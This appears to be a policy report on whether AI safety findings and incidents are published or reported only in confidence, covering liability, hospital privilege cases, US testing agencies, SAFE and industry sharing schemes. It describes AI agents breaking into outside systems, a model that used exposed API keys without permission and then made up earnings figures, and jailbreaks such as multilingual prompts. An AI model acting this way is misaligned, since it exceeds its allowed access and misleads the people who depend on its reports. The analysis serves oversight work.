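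The argument also depends on publication adding greatly to a company's legal risk, yet a court may be able to order the release of a confidential report anyway. Publication makes more difference to people who do not yet know that they were harmed or that the company was responsible. If some of them have valid claims, the company's interest in avoiding those claims is a poor reason for secrecy. A safe harbour could reduce the fear of punishment without hiding the report.

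Fear of lawsuits can also encourage disclosure. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a company that investors can sue for concealing unfavourable information. The risk of being sued makes the company less likely to volunteer good news, but they conclude that stricter law may still be an efficient way to get more information to investors, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive. The model may soon apply directly to AI developers, since Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

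The effect of liability also depends on the rule a court applies. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms would then take enough care to avoid liability, leaving buyers to bear the remaining harm. A duty to publish could still discourage testing, just as it could without liability.

Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation no longer need to know the risk, so compulsory publication makes no difference in the basic model. If users can take precautions, the company may even want to publish bad news, because it would otherwise pay for accidents that a warning could have prevented.

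This solution works less well for the gravest AI risks. A company cannot fully compensate victims for damage that exceeds its assets, and no payment can bring back people who died. Victims also have to identify the company responsible, which Hugging Face could not do until OpenAI came forward. Liability may reduce the need for publication when harms are modest and easy to trace, but it is not a reliable substitute.

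### Existence, severity and method

Fear that attackers will use a published finding is a reason to ask which parts of it are dangerous. A finding includes the fact that a problem exists, its severity and the method for producing it, and each part is useful to different people. The table considers these parts separately for the invented case, supposing that an outsider can trigger the log-ins by planting a file.

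| Part of the finding | In the invented case | Who might misuse it | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model has used a password that was not part of its task | Attackers, who would learn where to look | Moderate until the developer has warned customers, then weak |
| Severity | It did so in 9 of 300 runs and entered a second machine | Attackers, who would learn how often an attempt might work | Weak once anyone can test the model |
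| Method | The exact file and instructions that provoke the log-in | Attackers, who could copy them | Strong while the method still works |
| Design of the repair | How the developer retrained the model | Competitors, and attackers looking for a way round it | Often strong |

Withholding the success rate from a published account of a flaw's severity would do more to mislead customers than to stop attackers. If each attempt succeeds 3% of the time, publishing that rate tells an attacker that 23 tries give about an even chance of at least one success. But anyone who already had the method could learn this by trying it, while a customer told only that the problem is "rare" may badly underestimate it.

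In a few cases, the existence of a finding can remain sensitive for longer. Naming a pathogen that a model can help someone produce may direct a malicious reader towards it, even without instructions. The developer could still publish that the model failed a test of biological risk, how serious evaluators judged the failure to be, and what the developer did in response.

Outsiders can ask a lot about a breach without seeking a method of attack. Arnold and Llerena, for example, ask how much effort OpenAI needed to regain control after the Hugging Face breach and how quickly it told the people affected. The answers would help readers judge the company and would be of little use to an attacker. But a full description of the test environment's remaining weaknesses could help someone break into it or help another agent break out.

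They also point out that most of the outside experts who helped analyse the breach did not work for a government. Some of the best questions came from academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI's competitors. A confidential report to a state agency would have reached none of these people.

The same separation should apply to trade secrets. A competitor cannot build a better model just from learning that another developer's model misused a password. Publication may embarrass the developer and reduce its sales, but that is different from losing a valuable technique. The developer has a stronger claim to protect its training data, source code and the details of its safeguards. The published version could give the result and omit the technique, as in the reports that Kolt and colleagues propose sending to competitors.

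### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Publication can also make companies behave more safely. Polinsky and Shavell's model largely leaves out this benefit because it focuses on what firms and buyers know. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator. In 2009 the agency began publicly naming facilities that had broken its rules, usually by writing to local newspapers.

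OSHA issued a press release when a penalty passed a threshold. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the threshold was $40,000 or $45,000, and two OSHA regions had already adopted the rule in 2002. Workplaces with penalties just above the threshold should otherwise resemble those just below it, so Johnson could separate the effect of publicity from that of having a serious violator nearby.

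After a press release, other workplaces within roughly three miles had 73% fewer violations. They also had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. According to Duke University, where Johnson works, the improvement was greater than if OSHA had inspected each of the nearby facilities directly.

OSHA finds violations only at the workplaces it inspects, so a press release could distort the comparison if it also changes which workplaces the agency inspects. Johnson's online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* considers this possibility. The fall in injuries makes it less likely that the improvement existed only in inspection records.

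Johnson's findings weaken the claim that publicity simply leads companies to hide safety problems, but they do not show that companies will keep running their own tests if they must publish the results. OSHA inspectors found these violations, so an employer could not avoid the press release by choosing not to look for problems. The surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania, by contrast, could influence their published results by refusing risky patients. Mandatory publication is therefore easier to justify when it covers findings by outside evaluators whose access the developer cannot withdraw, or tests the developer cannot skip.

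The evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly responses from their workers. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect, although workers now also publicise bad practices on social media. AI companies compete for skilled engineers, who might refuse to join a developer with a poor safety record or press their own employer to do better. Engineers cannot respond in these ways to California's confidential incident reports if they never hear about them.

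## Can a confidential channel weaken the duty to publish?

The displacement argument against confidential reporting is that a developer that can report dangerous behaviour in confidence may come to see publishing it as unnecessary. If the agency that receives the report keeps it secret, the public may learn less than if the channel had never existed. American courts have faced a version of this argument in disputes over hospital records. There is less evidence from AI, though in 2026 the US government's testing centre stopped publishing its assessments of models while it continued to test them.

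### Four premises

The argument combines four claims about a finding:

1. People treat the private report as fulfilling the duty to publish, or as making publication unnecessary.
2. The recipient cannot publish the finding, or chooses not to.
3. The finding does not come out in some other way.
4. Outsiders would have done something useful with it.

If any one of these is false, the private report has cost the public little.

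The Southwest Airlines case illustrates the first premise, because an FAA inspector let a private report substitute for the duty to ground uninspected aircraft. A law can prevent this by keeping the duties separate, as California's SB 53 does: a developer that reports an incident must still publish its transparency report. But SB 53 does not require the developer to publish an account of the incident. For most incidents, then, a confidential report could replace only a disclosure that the developer might have made voluntarily.

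The second premise is easier to support. California exempts the reports it receives from public-records requests, and a government body may withhold findings even when no such rule applies. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run by NIST and Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST never published the completed report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment, so the reason is unconfirmed. A former NIST staff member said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden.

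That exercise also shows the limits of the third premise. Dozens of people took part, company representatives attended, and some people who knew about the report talked to a journalist. The public therefore knows that the report exists, how many attacks succeeded and what a few of them were. A finding that only a developer's own staff have seen is much less likely to leak.

The fourth premise holds more strongly for some findings than for others. In the NIST exercise, researchers got Meta's Llama model to give information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Companies that run their own copies of Llama could have tested their safeguards in those languages if they had known. Doctors could have used the unpublished antidepressant trials when they chose treatments. But few readers could use the details of a weapons jailbreak to protect themselves.

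### What would developers have published anyway?

Defenders of confidential channels reply that a channel does not reduce publication when developers would have kept their findings private anyway. Where no law requires publication, they argue, a developer that reports privately gives the agency information it could have withheld, and the public knows no less than it otherwise would.

This reply has some support in Congress. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties wrote to the chamber's leaders about the recent AI break-ins. They argued that the country cannot rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. If companies choose which incidents to publish, a duty to report privately could cover the ones they leave out.

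The same letter also suggests a drawback that the reply does not address. The ten members asked for legislation because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents publicly. If the three companies had told only an agency, the members might have had no reason to write. A confidential channel can make a new publication duty less likely, even if it leaves every existing one intact, because legislators do not see the incidents that would persuade them to create it. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

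An invented example shows why the two sides can look at the same facts and disagree. Suppose developers make 100 safety findings a year.

| | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 | 14 |
| Known to the agency but unpublished | 0 | 56 |
| Known only to the developer | 80 | 30 |

With the channel, someone outside the developer knows about 70 findings instead of 20, as defenders of the channel would expect. But the number published falls from 20 to 14, so the public knows less. The defenders would be right that the channel only adds knowledge if the number published stayed at 20.

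To choose between the two accounts, a researcher needs to estimate the first column by comparing similar findings, some eligible for the channel and some not, before and after it opened. Counting how many private reports an agency later publishes is not enough, because some of the unpublished findings would have stayed secret even without the channel.

GOLD EAGLE may allow one such comparison. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026 as a clearinghouse in which AI developers, operators of critical infrastructure and federal agencies coordinate the finding and repair of software flaws. Participation is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The clearinghouse handles software flaws but not jailbreaks, so a researcher could check whether developers published fewer flaws relative to jailbreaks after July. The researcher would have to allow for embargoes, since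 a flaw reported in July might properly stay secret until October. Hugging Face also announced its breach two days after the launch, and developers then became more open about break-ins, which would complicate the comparison. No published study has yet made it.

### Privileged reports in American hospitals

Courts have considered the displacement problem most directly in disputes about medical errors. After the Institute of Medicine's study, Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. It lets hospitals report errors to patient safety organisations, federally listed bodies that look for patterns across many providers. Material that a hospital prepares for such an organisation and reports to it is privileged, regardless of state law.

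The Act's privilege does not cover medical records, other original records, or information that the hospital collects or keeps separately, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organisation. But a hospital may use a single electronic form for every mishap, so that a nurse's one entry is used both for reporting to the patient safety organisation and for meeting the hospital's duties under state law. The Act is unclear about whether a record with both purposes is privileged.

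In an early decision in 2012, an Illinois appeals court held that a state regulator could not obtain Walgreens' reports of medication errors involving three pharmacists. The court found the reports privileged because the pharmacy chain had sent them privately to a patient safety organisation. However, the decision did not depend on any state rule requiring Walgreens to make the reports.

*Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) did involve such a rule. Luvetta Goff died after complications from elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital. Her estate sued the surgeons and asked for an incident report that a surgical nurse had entered in the hospital's patient safety system. A lower appeals court had ruled that the federal privilege covers only documents in which a hospital analyses its own conduct. The Kentucky Supreme Court found that reading too narrow but still ruled largely for the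 estate, because a Kentucky regulation required hospitals to keep incident reports. The information normally found in such reports was therefore not privileged, and the estate could seek it after a judge had examined the document privately. The dissenting justices thought the ruling would undermine the protection Congress promised.

In May 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance that made a similar distinction. The department said that hospitals cannot use the Act to escape obligations to regulators. A record made to meet such an obligation is not privileged, even if the hospital also sends it to a patient safety organisation. Extra analysis is privileged if it is prepared solely for that organisation. The department suggested that hospitals could keep separate systems for the two. The guidance is the department's interpretation, and courts do not have to follow it.

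Later that year, the Kentucky Supreme Court revised its approach in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*. A hospital may now keep everything in its patient safety system, including information that the state requires. Courts should leave the system alone if the hospital has met its reporting and record-keeping duties. Otherwise, a judge may review the files and separate out the information the state required, which is not privileged.

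*Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) went further than either Kentucky decision. In 2004 Florida voters approved Amendment 7, which gives patients a right under the state constitution to see a hospital's records of adverse medical incidents, including those involving other patients, whose identities stay hidden. Jean Charles sued on behalf of his sister Marie, who had suffered a severe neurological injury, and requested these records. The hospital handed over some, including two reports about her, but withheld others that it had placed in its patient safety system. An appeals court sided with the hospital.

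The Florida Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the records fell outside the federal privilege because Florida law required the hospital to create and keep them, and the state constitution gave patients access to them. The court also held that the federal Act did not override Amendment 7. The US Supreme Court declined to hear either *Tibbs* or *Charles*, so there is no national ruling.

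| Case | Who wanted the records | State rule requiring them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walgreens (Illinois, 2012) | A state regulator | None that affected the decision | Privileged |
| *Tibbs* (Kentucky, 2014) | A patient's estate | Hospital regulation | Required information not privileged |
| *Clouse* (Kentucky, 2016) | Plaintiffs in a malpractice suit | Hospital regulation | Privileged if the hospital has met its state duties |
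| *Charles* (Florida, 2017) | A patient's guardian | Statutes and the state constitution | Not privileged |

These cases support the first premise as a description of how institutions behave. Hospitals and a pharmacy chain did argue that outsiders could not obtain the records because of their private reports. The argument failed where state law independently required the records and succeeded where no such law applied. Even where it failed, those seeking the records had to litigate for access, which a patient with a smaller claim might not have been able to afford.

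The line between the two kinds of record is still unsettled. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Florida held, in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, that a record can be privileged even if the hospital also uses it for other purposes. That conflicts with the 2016 guidance, which reserves the privilege for material prepared solely for a patient safety organisation. Federal and state courts may therefore rule differently on whether a hospital's record is privileged.

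The private channel seems to have survived the rulings, despite the fears of the dissenters in Kentucky. In a 2018 survey by the health department's inspector general, 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. The survey does not show whether hospitals in Florida and Kentucky became less candid.

None of the cases involved a full duty to publish, since Amendment 7 gives access only to patients. The principle still applies to AI laws. SB 53 does not make a developer's own logs privileged, so a court could still order their release. But a citizen who wanted California's incident reports would be in a weaker position than Marie Charles, because no separate law like Amendment 7 entitles the public to them.

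### The American testing centre stops publishing

The US government's main body for testing AI models began as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, has no power to compel developers, and depends on agreements with them to test models before release.

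Its published work allowed outsiders to compare models, which could help a company choose between them. In late 2024 it issued joint reports with its British counterpart on tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

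The centre's public role shrank in the spring of 2026. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. Six days later the announcement had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. The following week, the press reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times).

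The people who described the instruction to the Journal said it would last while the administration implemented the order. That is the only specific reason anyone has reported, and it comes from unnamed sources. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman did not explain the halt, but said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

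The order's main product, a framework for testing models before release, was complete by the start of August. Three months later the centre was still not publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 report by the Associated Press. The halt was temporary but had no end date, and it had lasted at least five months. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

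Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but the Associated Press does not name the members who asked or describe any answer. On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent a letter about a related matter, the government's limits on access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they asked for an unclassified explanation within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. In the passages MeriTalk quotes, they did not ask about the centre's missing reports.

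The centre has kept testing models, so developers still have a private route to the government. Its parent, NIST, has kept publishing advice, including the October practices for handling control incidents. Only the publication of findings about particular models has stopped. Analysts cited in the Journal's report predicted this would happen if security agencies gained control, because a civilian agency had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers.

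This is the clearest AI example of the second premise, but an imperfect example of displacement. No law had ever required the centre to publish. No one has reported that developers asked for the halt, and OpenAI was lobbying for a stronger centre at the time. The public lost a source of findings because officials decided to close it. A confidential channel made that possible only by allowing testing to continue without publication.

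### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a useful comparison because, like CAISI, it is a government body without regulatory powers, and it tests models from some of the same companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

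The absence may mean that CAISI found nothing, or that the developers left out flaws it reported to them. Lower funding may also be part of the explanation. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual funding at $10 million, about an eighth of that of AISI, its British counterpart. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference between the two records comes from CAISI finding fewer flaws and how much from fewer being published.

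AISI has also published findings itself, in varying detail. In May 2024 it released results on five models identified only by colour, so readers learned that basic jailbreaks worked on all of them but not whose models they were. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which combined results from many models, reported that testers needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse that worked across many requests in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve, but it does not help a customer choose a safer product.

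Britain's record is evidence that a state body can publish the severity of a weakness while withholding the method, so the sensitivity of the subject does not by itself explain the American halt in publication. American testers may know more that is secret, particularly about cyberattacks, which would justify a shorter report.

It also gives some support to people who doubt the third premise, because a finding that one government withholds may become public through another. But the support is limited, because AISI's access depends on the developers' cooperation, and much of what it finds reaches the public through reports the developers write.

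### The White House's unpublished framework

The June order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. A classified benchmark determines which models qualify (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

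On 3 August the White House announced that the framework for this testing was complete, but did not describe its contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would receive the details. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), officials presented the final version at a meeting in early August and did not let attendees scan or photograph it. Axios' sources also said that the framework contained no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The Hugging Face breach, which had become public less than three weeks earlier, was such an incident.

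The framework is a set of rules, not a safety finding, so keeping it secret does not directly hide anything about a model. But outsiders who do not know the rules cannot judge whether the government or a developer has followed them, or notice that testers skipped something they had to examine. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers also complained about the secrecy. These developers could have used the information, for example, to prepare a model for the tests.

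The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the organisation's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, and which customers get them first, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government would presumably dispute that it is choosing which products companies can release, since the order describes the programme as voluntary.

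On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of 30 records, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with the plaintiffs.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
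|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

Two of these grounds bear directly on displacement. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects information about digital threats that companies voluntarily share with the government. Congress meant it to encourage private reports, but the government now relies on it to withhold a framework that officials wrote. The government also says it identified the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that the AI companies had submitted. Companies may have a fair claim to keep their full customer lists secret,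 but the messages record an official decision about who may use a powerful model before everyone else. That decision can then be kept secret because the information behind it was confidential.

The national security exemption that the government cited in October applies only to properly classified material. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, wrote in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and the framework was not. The August report may have been wrong, the government may have classified the document later, or it may be applying the exemption too broadly. A judge can examine the document in private to find out, but the documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed include no court ruling on the government's grounds.

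The framework's effect on what developers publish is unknown. Nothing made public so far suggests that it forbids them from publishing their own findings, and state laws still require them to publish transparency reports. The risk is that a developer will leave a result out of a report because officials have seen it and asked for discretion. SB 53 would permit the omission if it were necessary to protect national security or comply with another law.

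### Has anyone used a private report as a reason not to publish?

No AI developer is publicly known to have refused to publish a finding because it had already told a government. This is weak evidence that the practice does not exist, because a developer rarely has to explain why it kept a finding secret when the public doesn't know the finding exists.

Officials have come closer than developers to letting confidential reporting displace publication. The October letter cites companies' confidential submissions as a reason to withhold records. In Australia, a security official proposed that neither his agency nor OpenAI should publish anything about the Medicare break-in without the other's consent. Both examples concern agencies that receive private information, which suggests that people worried about displacement should watch agencies at least as closely as developers.

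Private notice has also led to publication. In July 2025 CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws that, combined with another technique, could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. CAISI told OpenAI, which repaired the flaws within one business day. Both organisations published accounts of the episode that September. OpenAI's private email to Services Australia also led the prime minister to announce the Medicare break-in.

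These cases are poor guides to the rest because those involved had reasons to disclose them. In the ChatGPT Agent case, the flaws were fixed and the story reflected well on both sides. In the Australian case, an outside company had entered the recipient government's own systems, so ministers had a reason to speak. An agency has much less reason to publish a report about a serious fault that has no fix, in a model that its own departments use.

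### Displacement by law, by habit and by classification

A private report can prevent publication in three ways, and a reform that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

| | What stops publication | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A privilege, an exemption from public-records law, or a rule that one report satisfies another duty | The Illinois regulator's failure to obtain Walgreens' reports | A statute stating that private reporting leaves other duties unchanged |
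| Habit | An official or company decides not to publish, although the law allows it | CAISI's halt, as reported | A publication date that applies unless someone gives reasons |
| Classification | Disclosure would be a crime or a breach of security rules | The benchmark that selects models for federal testing | An unclassified summary, and review by people with security clearance |

Displacement by law is the easiest kind to find because anyone can read the statute. The drafting matters a great deal. The 2005 Act was meant to preserve hospitals' other obligations, but courts still had to decide how this applied to records with two purposes. An AI law could avoid some of that litigation by stating that a fact the developer must publish stays public even if confidential reports also contain it. Any federal law that pre-empts state publication duties would need equally careful drafting.

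A habit of withholding findings is harder to correct, because there may be no rule to repeal. CAISI already had permission to publish until officials told it to stop, so giving it permission would have changed nothing. A duty to publish by a set date would force an official who wanted to withhold a report to make a decision that others could question. Non-disclosure agreements can also keep findings unpublished, and a new publication duty for agencies would not release the researchers who have signed them.

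Some findings should be classified, and it would be unsafe for a deadline to force their publication. For example, a test might show which military system a model can break into. Members of congressional committees with access to classified material could check whether the government responded properly, though they could not tell the public exactly what they saw. The senators' request for an unclassified answer with a classified annex is a modest version of this split between public and secret information.

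American rules generally allow officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which could help protect developers' freedom to publish. If a developer runs its own test before giving a model to the government, it should normally remain free to publish the result, even if officials later repeat the test and classify their own result. If it leaves a test entirely to the government, it may have no result of its own to publish. Developers that join the White House's programme would therefore benefit from completing and recording their own assessments first, much as the 2016 guidance advised hospitals to keep the records they had to provide to others separate from those they shared in confidence.

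## Designs that combine private reporting with publication

A confidential channel is less likely to displace publication if its rules state in advance what must be published, by when, and who may withhold it. Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions, including who sends and receives reports, whether senders stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. When a scheme includes publication, it also matters who decides to withhold a finding and who can check that decision.

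Four designs for reporting AI safety findings take different approaches. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share findings with one another. In August 2026, a coalition of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft scheme for reporting incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI has had its own disclosure framework since September. A large group of researchers has proposed that outside auditors read developers' confidential records and publish their conclusions.

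| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE draft | OpenAI's framework | Outside audits (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | Other member companies | Affected organisations, then the exchange | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams | The auditor, then the company's board and sometimes a regulator |
| What protects the reporter? | Limits on how recipients use the information | Confidential handling, but no legal immunity | Press accounts mention nothing specific | Secure access and non-disclosure agreements |
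| What becomes public, and when? | General updates, on no fixed schedule | A preliminary report within 30 days, where appropriate, and shared guidance | A report within 6 or 12 business days, or longer if third parties are involved | A summary or redacted report after the audit |
| Who decides to withhold? | Apparently the Forum and its members | Apparently the member that had the incident | OpenAI's technical staff | The auditor and the company |
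| Who can check that decision? | Nobody outside, as far as is known | Press accounts name nobody | Press accounts name nobody | A proposed body that would oversee auditors |

### What six developers tell one another

The Forum's agreement of March 2025 covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or tamper with it, and evidence about who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are those that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The nine log-ins would probably count as a vulnerability if an outsider could provoke them. Even if no outsider could, they might be covered by the Forum's mention of "model autonomy".

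A member may use what it receives for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these include designing tests, improving safeguards and generating training data to correct a known weakness. A rival could therefore add the stray-password tasks to its own tests, but could not use the information to build a more attractive product. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which is necessary when competitors exchange information in private.

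The agreement is a sensible way to spread a warning among the six companies that have piloted it, but outsiders get very little from it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". It also found no visible evidence that xAI, which is not one of the six, systematically shared incident data with other companies. The Forum has since published the permitted uses, but customers still cannot find out whether a jailbreak known to all six companies works on the model they pay for.

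The Forum wants to bring in other developers and is exploring what it could share with governments, but neither step would give the public any information. The Forum could publish a yearly count of the findings exchanged in each category and of the safeguards that members changed as a result. These counts would not reveal any method of attack, and they would let outsiders judge the Forum's claim that sharing works.

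### SAFE's stages and deadlines

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. About a week later, the alliance published SAFE as a request for comments. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

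Members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes the draft as specifying that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", even if the model or its operator believed the environment was simulated. This test is much easier to apply than California's, under which a developer may need to establish that its model was deceptive. It would cover the Hugging Face breach regardless of what the agents were trying to do.

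The draft sets these deadlines, according to Axios and Cybersecurity Dive:

- as soon as possible, notify affected organisations
- within 72 hours, tell customers about any credible exposure of their data
- within four business days, send SAFE an initial confidential report
- within 30 days, publish a preliminary factual report
- within 90 days, provide an update on repairs

Members would preserve the evidence, including prompts, permissions and records of the tools an agent used. SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that the exchange could publish reusable tests, rules for detecting misbehaviour, and recommended settings. These would help small companies that run agents but have no security researchers.

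The Medicare break-in illustrates what the deadlines might achieve. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August. If the deadlines had run from that date, SAFE would have received a confidential report by 18 August, and the public a preliminary account by 11 September, 13 days before the prime minister's announcement. More importantly, Services Australia would have found out in August instead of on 10 September.

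But the duty to publish has a large exception. Axios describes the 30-day report as due "when appropriate", and Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft as saying it is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A security delay is easy to justify while a portal is still open to attack, but the legal constraint is vaguer, because almost any company that expects a lawsuit could claim a legal reason to wait.

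The scheme would also bind only those who join. When the draft appeared, the Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In early September the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. Later news coverage does not appear to mention an adopted version or a pilot.

### No public institution in NASA's place

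Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the alliance modelled SAFE on NASA's aviation reporting system. He compared the harness, the software that runs an agent and has access to everything it does, to a flight recorder. The aviation comparison fits the evidence better than the institution that would receive it, because pilots report to a public body with no commercial interest in what they admit, whereas SAFE is built around participating organisations, with government agencies as "non-controlling observers".

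Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former UN official, thinks the draft's main weakness is that it lacks an international public institution. In CircleID, he compares SAFE with the private body that began coordinating internet names after a 1998 American policy paper he worked on. He thinks private leadership brought speed and technical competence, but that the body's founders wrongly assumed they could add international legitimacy later. By his account, gaining that legitimacy took until 2016. An incident exchange would similarly fix its definitions during its pilot phase, and governments and users who joined afterwards would have to accept them.

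The Linux Foundation says SAFE should operate neutrally, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. That would stop Nvidia from burying a report about itself, but it would not help much if all the members preferred to keep quiet about a weakness they shared.

Accascina proposes publishing the lessons from reports while keeping the reports themselves confidential. He argues that publishing them also serves members' interests, because any membership would leave out many AI developers, whose repeated mistakes can harm members too. A company could correct errors and point out concrete dangers before publication, but embarrassment would not justify withholding a lesson.

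He also wants exceptions to be reviewable, but he would not give the international institutions access to the confidential reports. Unless someone else read the withheld material, reviewers could only judge whether the company's explanation sounded plausible.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag an instance of misaligned behaviour for the safety and alignment teams to review, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* adds that technical staff decide whether to disclose it. The company can publish before it has fully solved the problem, which removes a common reason for delay.

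One of OpenAI's first six reports describes an incident similar to the nine log-ins. A model looking for a company's earnings figures searched for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for online services, and used them without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. OpenAI had no known legal duty to publish this.

The company also cautioned that the six reports were individual instances and did not reflect how often such behaviour occurs. Readers therefore could not tell whether a model misused keys once in ten tasks or once in a million. A report on the invented case would be more useful to customers if it included the figure of 9 in 300.

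### GovAI's recommendations

California officials have said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research organisation GovAI published on 18 September 2026. The brief adds that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but that EU rules did not require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers.

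GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This would fill most of the gap in state law, since nearly all the known break-ins of 2026 happened during training or tests. The proposal conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's view that near misses belong in voluntary channels. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses would be SAFE's most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an account of an agent that probes a boundary and fails.

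Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would also require an independent investigation. To make investigations possible, GovAI would have regulators specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did what. Such identification would have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew an agent had attacked it but not whose. After an investigation, developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that they made them, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. GovAI also suggests piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.

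Governments could carry out most of these recommendations without informing the public. Near-miss reports go to an authority, preserved logs stay with the developer, and lessons shared across the industry go to other developers. An independent investigation is the natural place to add a publication requirement, because it produces an account that the developer did not write. Without that requirement, the account could remain as confidential as the original report.

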